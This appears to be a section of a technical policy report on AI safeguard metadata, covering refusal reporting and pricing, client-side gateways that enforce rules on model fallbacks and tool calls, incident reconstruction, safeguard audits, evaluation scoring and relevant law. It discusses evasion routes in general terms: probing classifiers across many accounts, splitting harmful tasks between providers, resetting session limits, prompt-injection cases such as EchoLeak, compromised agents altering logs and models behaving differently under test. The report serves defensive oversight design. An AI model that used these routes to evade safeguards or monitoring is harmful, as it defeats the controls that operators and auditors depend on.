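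A better report would give the number of refusals for each model and category, with an estimate of how many were mistakes. Anthropic's 0.03% figure for the hidden safeguard was a useful example. Customers could use such figures to judge whether their own refusal rate was unusual. Publishing them a month or two late would keep attackers from using them to see the immediate effect of a new technique.

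Rate limits slow probing without hiding anything from customers. Anthropic says a refused request on its API still counts against the customer's limit. But limits on individual accounts do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. If each account could make 50 refused requests a day, 2,000 accounts could make 100,000. Strict limits would also hinder honest security companies, whose normal work triggers many refusals. Anthropic has published no figures on how much its limits reduce probing.

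### Charging for refusals

Anthropic also uses price as a deterrent. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic would not charge for the input if a classifier blocked a request before any output. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for such refusals in three categories: `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them.

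The charge for a refused request depends on its length. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a refused request of 412 tokens, the length in Anthropic's sample refusal, costs about 0.4 cents. An attacker could make 100,000 such attempts for $412, which would hardly deter a well-funded group. The same number of 100,000-token requests would cost $100,000 at the full price. The charge therefore deters attacks that need long conversations or documents much more than it deters short questions.

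Refusals before any output remain free in the `cyber` and `general_harms` categories, and when the category is `null`. Defenders therefore don't pay for mistaken refusals, but the charge also does nothing to discourage probing of the cybersecurity classifier, which restricts access to some of Fable 5's most dangerous abilities.

Honest customers in the three charged categories now pay for the provider's false alarms. A biologist whose harmless request is declined pays for the refusal and then for the fallback model's answer. The provider also has less reason to fix false alarms when it earns money from each one. Refunds for confirmed mistakes would largely solve this. Anthropic has not reported whether attempts to get around its safeguards fell after 24 September, so the case for the charge still rests on reasoning rather than on reported results.

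### What labels do to sales

A provider has good commercial reasons to keep unfavourable facts out of prominent fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic described the hidden safeguard on page 13 of the system card but left it out of the launch announcement. Looking weak can also have severe consequences. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says the US order against Fable 5 in June reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. A provider that lowered its own safeguard tier might fear a similar order as well as the loss of some customers.

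Providers can be tempted to overstate a model's capability class. A label such as "Critical" warns customers, but it also advertises an exceptionally powerful model. A company can also use the label as a respectable reason to restrict competitors, as Ball and others suspected in the case of Fable 5. Their suspicion is unproven, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the provider assign the class.

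A refusal can also have both safety and business reasons. Anthropic based its `frontier_llm` restriction on its commercial terms and the risks of faster AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them. A company deciding whether a refusal points to dangerous behaviour by its agent needs to know which reason applies. A separate field for the basis of the restriction, with values such as `safety`, `contract` and `law`, would be more useful here than a more specific refusal category.

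Buyers may prefer the service with the fewest restrictions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft limited internal use of Fable 5 because its classifiers require Anthropic to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft objected to the storage, not the classifiers, but the stronger safeguard still reduced use of Anthropic's model.

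Safeguards can also make a model look worse in comparisons. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher, while Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored only 0.9 points higher. A buyer who looked only at the ranking would see the lower score but not what the safeguards prevented. Listing a safeguard tier next to the score would show both.

Large customers could change these incentives by refusing to send sensitive work to any deployment without a current tier. A strong tier would then bring in business, but providers would also have a reason to fake one, so customers would have to insist on a tier that an outside tester had measured.

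## How client software turns the metadata into enforced rules

A customer can insist on a safeguard tier only if its software refuses to continue without one. A company can enforce this with a gateway of its own, placed between its agents and the models and tools they use. The gateway collects facts, and a policy engine compares them with the company's rules. For a coding agent that can write to the production system, the path has five steps:

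1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which looks up the catalogue facts about the requested model.
2. The policy engine decides whether the request may leave the company.
3. The gateway forwards the request and reads the response metadata, including which model answered.
4. The policy engine makes a second decision, on each tool call in the answer.
5. The gateway runs the tool call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.

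Companies can already buy much of this. In March 2026, Amazon began selling a policy engine for agents' tool calls (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine works with AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which can also carry model calls to several providers (AWS, *Inference targets*). Getting facts about risk into the engine is harder, because most controls in use today work with model names.

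### Approved-model lists in the large clouds

Amazon Bedrock makes models available by default, so a company that wants to restrict them has to write a rule. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* shows how to block every model except those on a list, for one account or a whole organisation. AWS advises against listing forbidden models, because someone would have to add each new model as it appears. But one of its sample lists of permitted models contains `amazon.nova-*`, where the asterisk matches any ending, so the list would permit a new Nova model before anyone at the company had tested it.

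Azure administrators can list approved publishers and exact model versions. Azure checks the list when someone deploys a model, not on each call. The list also covers Azure's model router, which chooses a model for each request. According to Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy*, developers can include only approved models in the router's set. This handles changing models well because the customer approves in advance every model that could answer a request. If the customer later withdraws approval for a model, though, Azure only flags the existing router deployment, and someone has to fix or delete it.

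Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* describes a list with separate permissions for calling, deploying and tuning each model. Administrators have to name every model and can't write a rule for a group, such as all models from other companies. The list applies to everyone in a project, so it can't reserve a model for the security team unless that team has its own project. Google has a separate switch for web search by partner models, which is off by default for projects that belong to an organisation. The switch is useful because the client can't stop the search tool once the request has been sent.

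None of these lists can express a rule about safeguards. They can stop an agent from calling an unapproved model, but they don't show whether an approved one is running with its usual protections.

### Routing by data policy

OpenRouter already enforces a data-handling rule that works the way a risk rule for safeguards would. If a client sets `data_collection` to `deny`, OpenRouter sends the request only to providers that don't collect user data. If no provider qualifies, the client gets an error, according to OpenRouter's *DataCollection*. The default is `allow`, so a request that omits the field may go to a provider that collects user data.

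Another setting, `zdr`, asks for zero data retention. Companies can turn it on for a whole account or a single request, but a request can't turn it off if it is on for the account. A safeguard tier should work the same way, so that a faulty program can make the company's rules stricter but never looser.

The labels are less reliable than the routing. OpenRouter says its data-policy labels reflect its "best knowledge" and warns that they are not definitive. Tangle, a smaller gateway, describes a more cautious approach in its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. Tangle lets independent operators serve requests but can't verify which provider each one uses, because the operators report this themselves. It therefore skips all of them when a customer asks for zero retention.

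A setting can also do less than its name suggests. With `zdr` set to true, OpenRouter may still use providers that keep prompts to prevent abuse, unless the customer's settings exclude them. The setting also doesn't cover the services behind tools, such as web search. A company that wrote rules around a field called `strong_safeguards` would likewise need to check how that field is defined.

OpenRouter treats some client settings as preferences and others as hard limits. A provider that misses the client's speed target moves to the end of the list but can still get the request, while a provider above the client's maximum price can't. A safeguard requirement has to work like the price limit. By default, OpenRouter may also send a request to a provider that doesn't support all of its parameters, and the provider ignores the unsupported ones. This would be dangerous for a setting like `access_programs`.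 Clients can set `require_parameters` to exclude such providers.

### An example record and five rules

The record below is an invented example of what a gateway could assemble for one answer from the coding agent. No provider returns it.

```json
{
  "requested_model": "claude-fable-5",
  "answering_model": "claude-fable-5",
  "answer_complete": true,
  "cyber_class": "high",
  "safeguard_tier": "strong",
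  "tier_expires": "2026-12-19",
  "classifier_status": "passed",
  "access_level": "standard",
  "access_checked_at": "2026-12-05T09:58:00Z"
}
```

The gateway can identify the answering model from Anthropic's response and can tell when the answer is complete. The company would have to supply the cybersecurity class itself because Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold. The tier would ideally come from an outside tester. The gateway has to get all these facts from API fields or the company's own records, never from text that the model wrote, because a malicious web page could cause the agent to claim falsely that a particular model had answered.

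These five rules, also invented, use the record:

```
1. permit sending source code
     if requested_model is in tested_models
     and cyber_class is "high" or lower
     and safeguard_tier is "strong"
     and tier_expires is in the future

2. forbid every tool call
     unless answer_complete is true

3. forbid production writes
     unless answering_model is in write_models

4. ask a person about production writes
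     unless classifier_status is "passed"

5. permit tool calls
     if access_level is "standard"
     and access_checked_at is under 60 seconds old
```

The policy engine applies rule 1 before the request and the others before a tool runs. "Forbid" overrides "ask", "ask" overrides "permit", and the engine denies anything that no rule permits. Cedar, the language in which AWS customers write such rules, works the same way apart from "ask", as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains.

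Rule 3 uses `unless` so that a missing fact leads to a refusal. If the response doesn't name the answering model, the engine can't match it to an entry in `write_models`, so it forbids the write. If the rule instead forbade writes by models in a `banned_models` list, the write would go ahead, because a missing name wouldn't match anything in that list either.

Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which lets software analyse a whole set of rules mathematically. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. As a result, an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, now gets the discount. People could easily misjudge this change because the extra condition looks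 stricter, but AWS's analysis tool reports that the new rule permits more.

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so "ask a person" needs another mechanism. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can make a decision depend on earlier events in the same session. In a sample from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. A company could similarly require approval of the exact change before the coding agent makes it.

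According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't work on rules that depend on history, and a rule that works when events happen in sequence can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. AWS's sample rule for a single-use approval seems to have this second weakness. It marks an approval as used only after a transfer has completed, so two transfers sent at the same moment might both pass. Counting requested transfers instead would probably prevent this, but a failed transfer would then use up the approval.

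### Four answers from the same agent

The agent asks Fable 5 to fix a security hole. Fable 5 is in `write_models`, but the company has never qualified Opus 4.8 for production writes. The table shows how the rules treat four possible answers.

| What happens | Change in the record | Reading a file | Writing to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers normally | None | Allow | Allow |
| Opus 4.8 answers after a refusal | `answering_model` is `claude-opus-4-8` | Allow | Deny, under rule 3 |
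| The gateway gets no classifier status | `classifier_status` is missing | Allow | Ask, under rule 4 |
| Opus 4.8 takes over partway through a streamed answer | `answer_complete` stays false until the end, when `answering_model` is `claude-opus-4-8` | Wait, then allow | Wait, then deny |

After a fallback, the agent can still read files, run tests, and prepare a patch for a person to install. If fallbacks happen often, the company can qualify Opus 4.8.

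The fallback also exposes a gap in rule 1. The policy engine approved sending the source code to Fable 5, but Anthropic then passed the request to Opus 4.8 without a new decision by the client. The code stayed at Anthropic, but it reached a deployment whose safeguards the client hadn't checked. The gateway should therefore apply rule 1 to every possible fallback model before it sends the request, much as Microsoft's policy covers every model that a router may choose. That requires the client to name its fallback models instead of accepting Anthropic's defaults.

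The third row would be the normal case today, because Anthropic doesn't report when a classifier ran and found nothing. Under these rules, every production write would therefore go to a person. A company that found this too slow could drop rule 4 for small, reversible changes, but it would then be assuming that the classifiers were running.

### Why tool calls have to wait

A gateway that filled in `answering_model` from the first event of a stream would record Fable 5 even if Opus 4.8 took over later, and would then let Opus 4.8 write to production. Rule 2 prevents this by holding every tool call until the gateway has read the whole stream.

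The wait is often short. If an answer takes 20 seconds and the tool call arrives after 15, rule 2 adds five seconds. A company can avoid the problem by turning streaming off if it doesn't need to show text as the model writes it. With streaming off, Anthropic leaves out the declined model's partial answer, including any tool call in it.

AWS's gateway can hide tools from the model if its rules would always deny them. This works for rules based on facts known before the call, such as the caller's access level. But the client sends the list of tools with the request, before anyone knows which model will answer, so removing dangerous tools in advance can't take the model into account.

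Some services give the client no chance to make a second decision. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* announced that Bedrock could find tools, offer them to a model and run the calls it chose, all within one API request. A company can still attach rules to the AgentCore gateway that runs the tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists what those rules can use: the caller, the tool, the resource, the tool's inputs, earlier events in the session and outside signals such as content-safety scores. The list doesn't include the name of the model that proposed the call. A company that needs rule 3 for production writes should keep the tool loop in its own software.

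In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, *input guardrails* check a request before the main model starts or while it is running. Running the check and the model at the same time is faster, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first if starting the agent would be too risky. Developers can also require approval for sensitive tools, so that the run pauses before the tool acts.

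### Stale permissions

A correct decision can rest on an out-of-date fact. OpenAI takes up to about 15 minutes to apply a change to a project's Daybreak access. If a company makes 200,000 calls a day, spread evenly, the number that could run under the old permission is:

200,000 × 15 / 1,440 ≈ 2,080 calls

At three times the average traffic, there would be 6,250 calls. Most would be harmless. If one in a hundred calls proposed a production write, there would be about 21 such writes at the average rate.

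If the gateway stores each access level for five minutes, it can lengthen the total delay to 20 minutes, or about 2,780 calls. Under the 60-second limit in rule 5, the gateway adds at most about 140 calls.

When a company withdraws a permission itself, it can enforce the change without waiting for OpenAI. Its gateway can start refusing requests as soon as an owner of the company's API organisation switches off Daybreak Red for the project, and can hold the tool calls in any answer that still comes back under `daybreak_red`.

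Delays in cloud policies can be much longer. After a company removes a model from its approved list on Azure, the router deployments that still use it can take up to 24 hours to appear on the compliance dashboard. At the same rate, 24 hours would allow 200,000 calls, plus those made while someone fixes the deployment.

Human approvals can also become outdated. OpenAI's toolkit can save a paused run and resume it when the reviewer answers, which might be the next morning. By then the safeguard tier may have expired, or the company may have lost its access. So the gateway should apply the rules again just before the tool runs, even if a person has already approved it.

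When a company adds or changes a history-based rule, AWS ends the open sessions governed by such rules, because their recorded history no longer fits the rules. A coding agent's next request then fails with a conflict error, and the agent has to open a new session with an empty history. Anyone who had approved a production write would have to approve it again. This is annoying but much safer than applying new rules to records made under old ones.

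### When a fact is missing

A policy engine can treat a missing fact as a reason to refuse (fail closed) or let the action through (*fail open*). The better choice depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose *p* is the chance that the action would in fact break the rule, *H* is the harm if it does, and *B* is the cost of blocking an acceptable action. Failing open costs *pH* on average and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so failing closed is cheaper when:

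*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If blocking a good production write costs $50 of an engineer's time and allowing a bad one causes $50,000 of damage, the company should fail closed whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%. For reading a public manual, both costs might be a dollar, and the threshold would be 50%. These amounts are only examples, but one setting for all tools is a poor choice when the thresholds can differ this much.

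The formula also understates the danger of failing open, because facts don't go missing at random. If a missing classifier status led to approval, a dishonest intermediary could get any tool call approved by deleting the field.

The main drawback of failing closed is that many actions can stop at once. Suppose 0.5% of the company's 200,000 daily responses lack a classifier status, and one in a hundred of those proposes a production write. Rule 4 would send about ten writes a day to a person, which is manageable. If a faulty update removed the field from every response, the number would rise to 2,000. Reviewers would probably start approving without reading, a problem that AWS calls "approval fatigue". Pausing production writes until someone repaired the gateway would be better.

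Developers also have to verify how their tools behave when a check breaks. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* documents a security product whose direct check fails open, so a result of `ALLOW` doesn't prove that the rules ran, and the developer has to call a separate function to find out. The product's wrapper for tools fails closed by default. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

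A trial can show how often strict rules would interrupt real work. AWS lets customers run its history-based rules in a log-only mode, which records the rules' results without blocking anything. Azure has a similar `Audit` setting. Someone has to remember to turn on enforcement afterwards, because a rule left in either mode blocks nothing even though it looks like protection in the configuration.

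### Chains of models

Coding agents often use several models for one task. One may plan the work, another search the code and a third write the change. A company could adopt a simple rule that sounds cautious, assigning the whole chain the highest capability class and the weakest safeguard tier of any model in it.

A rule that labels a chain of models by its highest capability level and weakest safeguards can be much too strict. Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes a patch and a small model writes its one-line description. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and has strong safeguards, while the small model is below every threshold and has weak safeguards. The rule would label the chain "Critical with weak safeguards", which the company would rightly forbid, although neither model fits that description.

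The rule can also be too lax. If one model rated High is good at finding flaws and another rated High is good at exploiting them, together they might carry out attacks that would count as Critical. OpenAI's definition allows for a model that uses tools, and a second model can serve as a tool. The chain would still be classed as High because neither model is rated above that.

For safeguards, the share of harmful requests that get through depends on how the models are connected. Suppose each of two classifiers misses 10% of harmful requests, independently of the other. If both have to pass a request before a tool runs, only 1% of harmful requests get through, so the "weakest tier" figure of 10% is too high. But if an attacker can send a request to any of ten models, each with such a classifier, the chance that at least one lets it through is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, so 10% is far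 too low. Real classifiers tend to miss some of the same requests, which would bring both results closer to 10%.

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless and give each part to a different provider. Even if every deployment in the chain has a strong tier, no classifier receives the whole task.

A better approach is to keep each model's class and tier together and apply the rules to every model whose output influenced the tool call. In the Astra example, both models could then pass. The combined label is still useful as a warning, and if it would break a rule, a person should review any production write. Chains that split a task between providers also need a check on the final action, whatever their labels.

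All this requires the labels to be passed along with the work, which current tools only partly ensure. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer, so neither checks the agents in between. OpenAI therefore recommends putting checks next to the tool that makes the change. OpenRouter passes the `zdr` setting on to the models its own subagent tool calls. AWS's history-based rules need an identity token. AWS forwards this token between its own components, but a company has to write code to pass it through anything else in the chain.

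### What client rules cannot do

The rules apply only to tool calls that go through the gateway. If the coding agent can open a command line and find a production password, it can change the production system without the policy engine checking the change. The production system should therefore accept changes only from the gateway's account, and the agent should never hold that account's credentials. OpenAI similarly recommends separate limits on files, networks and identities, in addition to reviewing tool calls.

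Client-side rules don't stop a malicious client, because someone using a stolen API key to write malware won't install a gateway that asks for approval. Even a company's own limits can fail if they depend on information the caller controls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows three money transfers in five minutes, but the count applies to one session and the caller chooses the session ID. AWS warns that a determined caller can reset the count by starting a new session.

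Providers therefore still need their own classifiers, access checks and power to suspend accounts. OpenAI can revoke a customer's access whether or not the customer's software cooperates. But providers have little information about what a tool call will do. A call named `update_config` might change a test machine or the system that serves every customer, and often only the company that built the tool knows which.

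## How auditors and regulators can use the records

When an agent's tool call causes damage, an investigator usually needs records from both the provider and the company that runs the agent. Auditors can use the same records to test whether a safeguard works as the provider describes, and evaluators can use them to identify which model produced a score.

### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose a coding agent changes a production setting at 14:05 and takes a customer website offline. The company calls Claude Fable 5 with fallback turned on, and its gateway keeps a log. An investigator could work backwards from the damage:

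1. Find the change in the production system's own log and match it to a tool call in the gateway's log.
2. Open the response that contained the tool call and read which model answered. In this case it was Opus 4.8.
3. Check the access level. OpenAI's responses report it, but for a Claude model the investigator has to work it out from the model ID and the company's account records.
4. Search earlier turns for the refusal that caused the switch. Because of sticky routing, the response with the tool call may not mention one.
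5. Find the policy engine's decision, the version of the rules and the facts it used. If the gateway had recorded Fable 5 as the answering model, that mistake would explain why the engine allowed the write.
6. Read what the model received before it proposed the change, including web pages and tool results, and look for planted instructions.

Only the last step needs the text of the conversation. An investigator can complete the others from metadata, which is smaller and usually less sensitive.

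In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of such incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the conditions in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled its task. They apply these groups to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures need different fixes, and telling them apart would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning.

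Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can reproduce the incident. An alias is useless for this, and even an exact ID may not be enough once the provider has retired the model. They therefore recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the original version.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list separates what the agent could do from what it did, for both its tools and its autonomy. For example, a design document may specify that a person approves every production write, while the log shows that nobody approved the one under investigation. The list also includes the identity behind each tool call, because an agent using an employee's permissions raises different questions from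 one with its own account.

### Testing a declared safeguard

An auditor first needs a declaration specific enough to test. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic says that the cybersecurity classifiers detect cyber use and make the model fall back to Opus 4.8, so that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An auditor can therefore test whether Opus 4.8 answers when cyber use is detected, and whether Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

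An auditor could test the classifier by sending a set of cyber tasks and some harmless programming tasks from an ordinary customer account with fallback on. For each response, the auditor would log the date, the answering model and the refusal category. Suppose Opus 4.8 answers 490 of 500 cyber tasks and Fable 5 answers the other ten. The auditor should read those ten responses, because they may be answers to harmless questions that the classifier rightly let through, or they may contain exploits. The programming tasks show how often the classifier stops legitimate work.

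Some evidence already supports Anthropic's description, at least for requests that don't try to evade the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic can retune the classifiers, and its API responses don't include the classifier version. An auditor who gets different results in October and November therefore can't tell whether the safeguard changed or the difference is due to chance. Ruling out chance requires a large enough sample, but a version field would settle the matter with much less work.

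### Which model an evaluation measured

An evaluation of Fable 5 may contain answers from another model. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains how the institute's testing software, Inspect, tracks these answers. For each call to a model, Inspect records which model produced the output. If a fallback model answered, Inspect adds a second entry with the requested model, the model that answered and the number of requests involved. Sticky turns get the same entry, so they aren't mistaken for answers from Fable 5.

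Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each test task, including those in subagents and in the software that grades the answers. An evaluator can filter the results for tasks with at least one fallback.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each needing one answer. Fable 5 answers 900 and gets 720 right. Opus 4.8 answers the other 100, or 10%, and gets 50 right. These figures are invented, but they give three defensible scores:

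| Scoring method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer | (720 + 50) / 1,000 | 77% |
| Count fallbacks as failures | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Leave fallbacks out | 720 / 900 | 80% |

A customer who uses the same fallback can expect about 77%, and a customer with no fallback can expect 72%. The 80% applies only to questions that the classifiers let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Fable 5's score without classifiers is unknown but lies between 72% and 82%, because it could have got all 100 of the missing questions wrong or all of them right. The width of this range always equals the share of fallbacks. If a rival model scored 78%, these results would not be enough to tell which model was more capable.

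Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score was 85.02% with those tasks included and 79.03% with them counted as failures. Fable 5.1 alone would have scored somewhere between 79.0%, if it had failed all 23 tasks, and 87.6%, if it had solved them all, which is still an informative range.

On another test, SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 85.1%. Fable 5.1 alone could have scored anywhere in that range, so the 22.90% score is almost useless as a measure of the model's capability. It may still be a fair estimate of the results customers would get with the same fallback settings.

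For agents, evaluators also have to choose whether to report fallbacks as a share of generations or of tasks. If each task takes 20 generations and a fallback model produces 10% of them at random, about 88% of tasks (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) contain at least one fallback generation. The real share would be lower because sticky routing concentrates fallbacks in fewer tasks. A figure such as "10% fallback" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies generations or tasks.

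Refusals can distort scores even when no other model answers. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary output, which typically scores zero and looks the same as a wrong answer. Evaluators can turn on `fail_on_refusal` to report an error instead. Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's API. On Bedrock, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning, so the same test can score lower there because nothing replaces the refused answers.

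UK AISI's documentation says that the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback answers. Anthropic's current `fallback` block does include the category, so evaluators who need it should keep the raw response.

To check an evaluation, auditors need to know more than which model was run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the evaluation used the named model but the score was still misleading. For example, some cybersecurity agents found the answers to their test in online blogs. Evaluators can catch this only if the log contains the agent's actions as well as its final answer.

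The three uses need overlapping records:

| Use | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing an incident | Time, response ID, requested and answering models, access level, safeguard events in earlier turns, rule version and decision, tool call and identity, and the conversation if available |
| Testing a declared safeguard | Prompt, date, type of account, access level, answering model, refusal category and classifier version |
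| Checking an evaluation | Requested and answering models for every generation, refusals, settings, agent's actions, and the grader's model and verdict |

### Making changes to a log visible

Ordinary log files are easy to alter. Inspect, for example, has a command that excludes a task from a finished test. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, the command recalculates the results and rewrites the file in place, recording who made the change and why. This is a sensible way to correct a mistake, but someone with permission to rewrite the file could also give a false reason or edit the file by other means, so evidence of tampering has to come from outside the file.

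A company can provide it with a chain of hashes, much like the one that protects a signed stream:

1. The gateway numbers each log entry and includes a hash of the previous entry.
2. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside auditor, who can't read the log from it.
3. In an investigation, the auditor recomputes the chain and compares it with the hashes received at the time.

If someone later changes the entry for 14:05, the chain will no longer match the hash that the auditor received at 15:00. The company could still rewrite entries before the next hourly hash, so a shorter interval is safer. The chain also can't show that an entry was true or that the gateway logged every call. The auditor can check for missing calls by comparing the number of entries with the provider's bill.

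Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules may design an attack those rules don't capture. The gateway should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

### What privacy rules and contracts let companies keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, though approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company doesn't normally keep conversation content from its API, except for its Fable and Mythos models, where it stores content for 30 days. It also says that Anthropic may keep flagged content even under a zero-data-retention contract. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts too,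 so it may still know that a classifier acted when it no longer has the prompt.

An investigator who starts 35 days after an incident will therefore probably find no copy of the conversation at the provider unless it was flagged earlier. The company's own log may be the only copy. A zero-retention contract doesn't stop the company from keeping a log, because it limits only what the provider stores.

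Retention can also deter testers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the secret test questions.

Both providers are looking for ways around this conflict. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. That signal may help OpenAI stop misuse, but an investigator can't reconstruct an incident from it alone.

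Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a different plan, in which customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and is offering some customers zero retention for Fable models in the meantime. A customer under investigation could then hold the main evidence about itself, which makes an outside copy of the hashes more important.

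Keeping a complete log is in tension with European privacy law, under which companies should keep no more personal data than they need. A practical compromise is to store metadata and conversations separately. The hash chain would contain the metadata and a hash of each conversation, so the company could delete the text after 30 days without breaking the chain. The company should mix a random secret value into each conversation's hash and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

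The metadata takes up little storage, so cost is a poor reason to discard it. At 1 kilobyte per call, a company that makes 200,000 calls a day would produce about 73 gigabytes a year. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins. They also recommend a longer initial period for riskier work, such as tasks that involve a user's financial accounts.

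### What the law requires as of December 2026

No law covered here requires a provider to return a capability class, safeguard tier or access level through its API. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the customers who need these facts. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers of general-purpose models to give "information and documentation" to companies that build AI systems on them. This material must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks.

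The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and training data. The list has no entry for safeguards. It also does not prescribe a file format, so a provider can comply with a PDF.

To meet these duties, providers can also follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It includes a form that marks who should receive each item. Companies that build on the model get its unique identifier and the names of its public versions. Evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash or a service's web address, goes only to the authorities, and only on request. That is an odd choice, since customers may unknowingly buy a substitute from a reseller.

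Providers that sign the code promise to update the documentation and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. An investigator could use those versions to find out what a provider had told its customers at the time of an incident. Signatories also promise to answer customers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A 14-day wait is reasonable for a company choosing a model, but far too slow for client software deciding whether to run a tool call.

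Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require measures against risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, but it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model when the provider supplies insufficient information or when the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk.

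The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to require access to a model's API or weights for an evaluation, and prohibits the provider from imposing constraints that materially impede it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of its access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The provider would then find it harder to recognise the test and behave better during it, but the Commission's own log would have to serve as the record. Evaluators would also need an ordinary account, because special access is unsuitable for testing the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

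The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, come closest to requiring machine-readable records. Pustozerova and colleagues note that these systems must log events throughout their lifetime and that companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act does not specify fields for tool calls or delegation, and six months may be too short to catch an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

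The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to publish a report with each new model. The report, which can be a system card on a website, must cover the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, among other things. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them.

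SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't need to include the model's ID. An incident in which an agent only took a website offline would normally fall far below the threshold, which mostly concerns deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses.

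| Rule | Documents | Machine-readable data | Live API field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Code of Practice form | Yes, for signatories | Not required | Not required |
| Commission's powers | Yes, on request | The Commission can set technical conditions for access | API access for evaluators, but no fields for customers |
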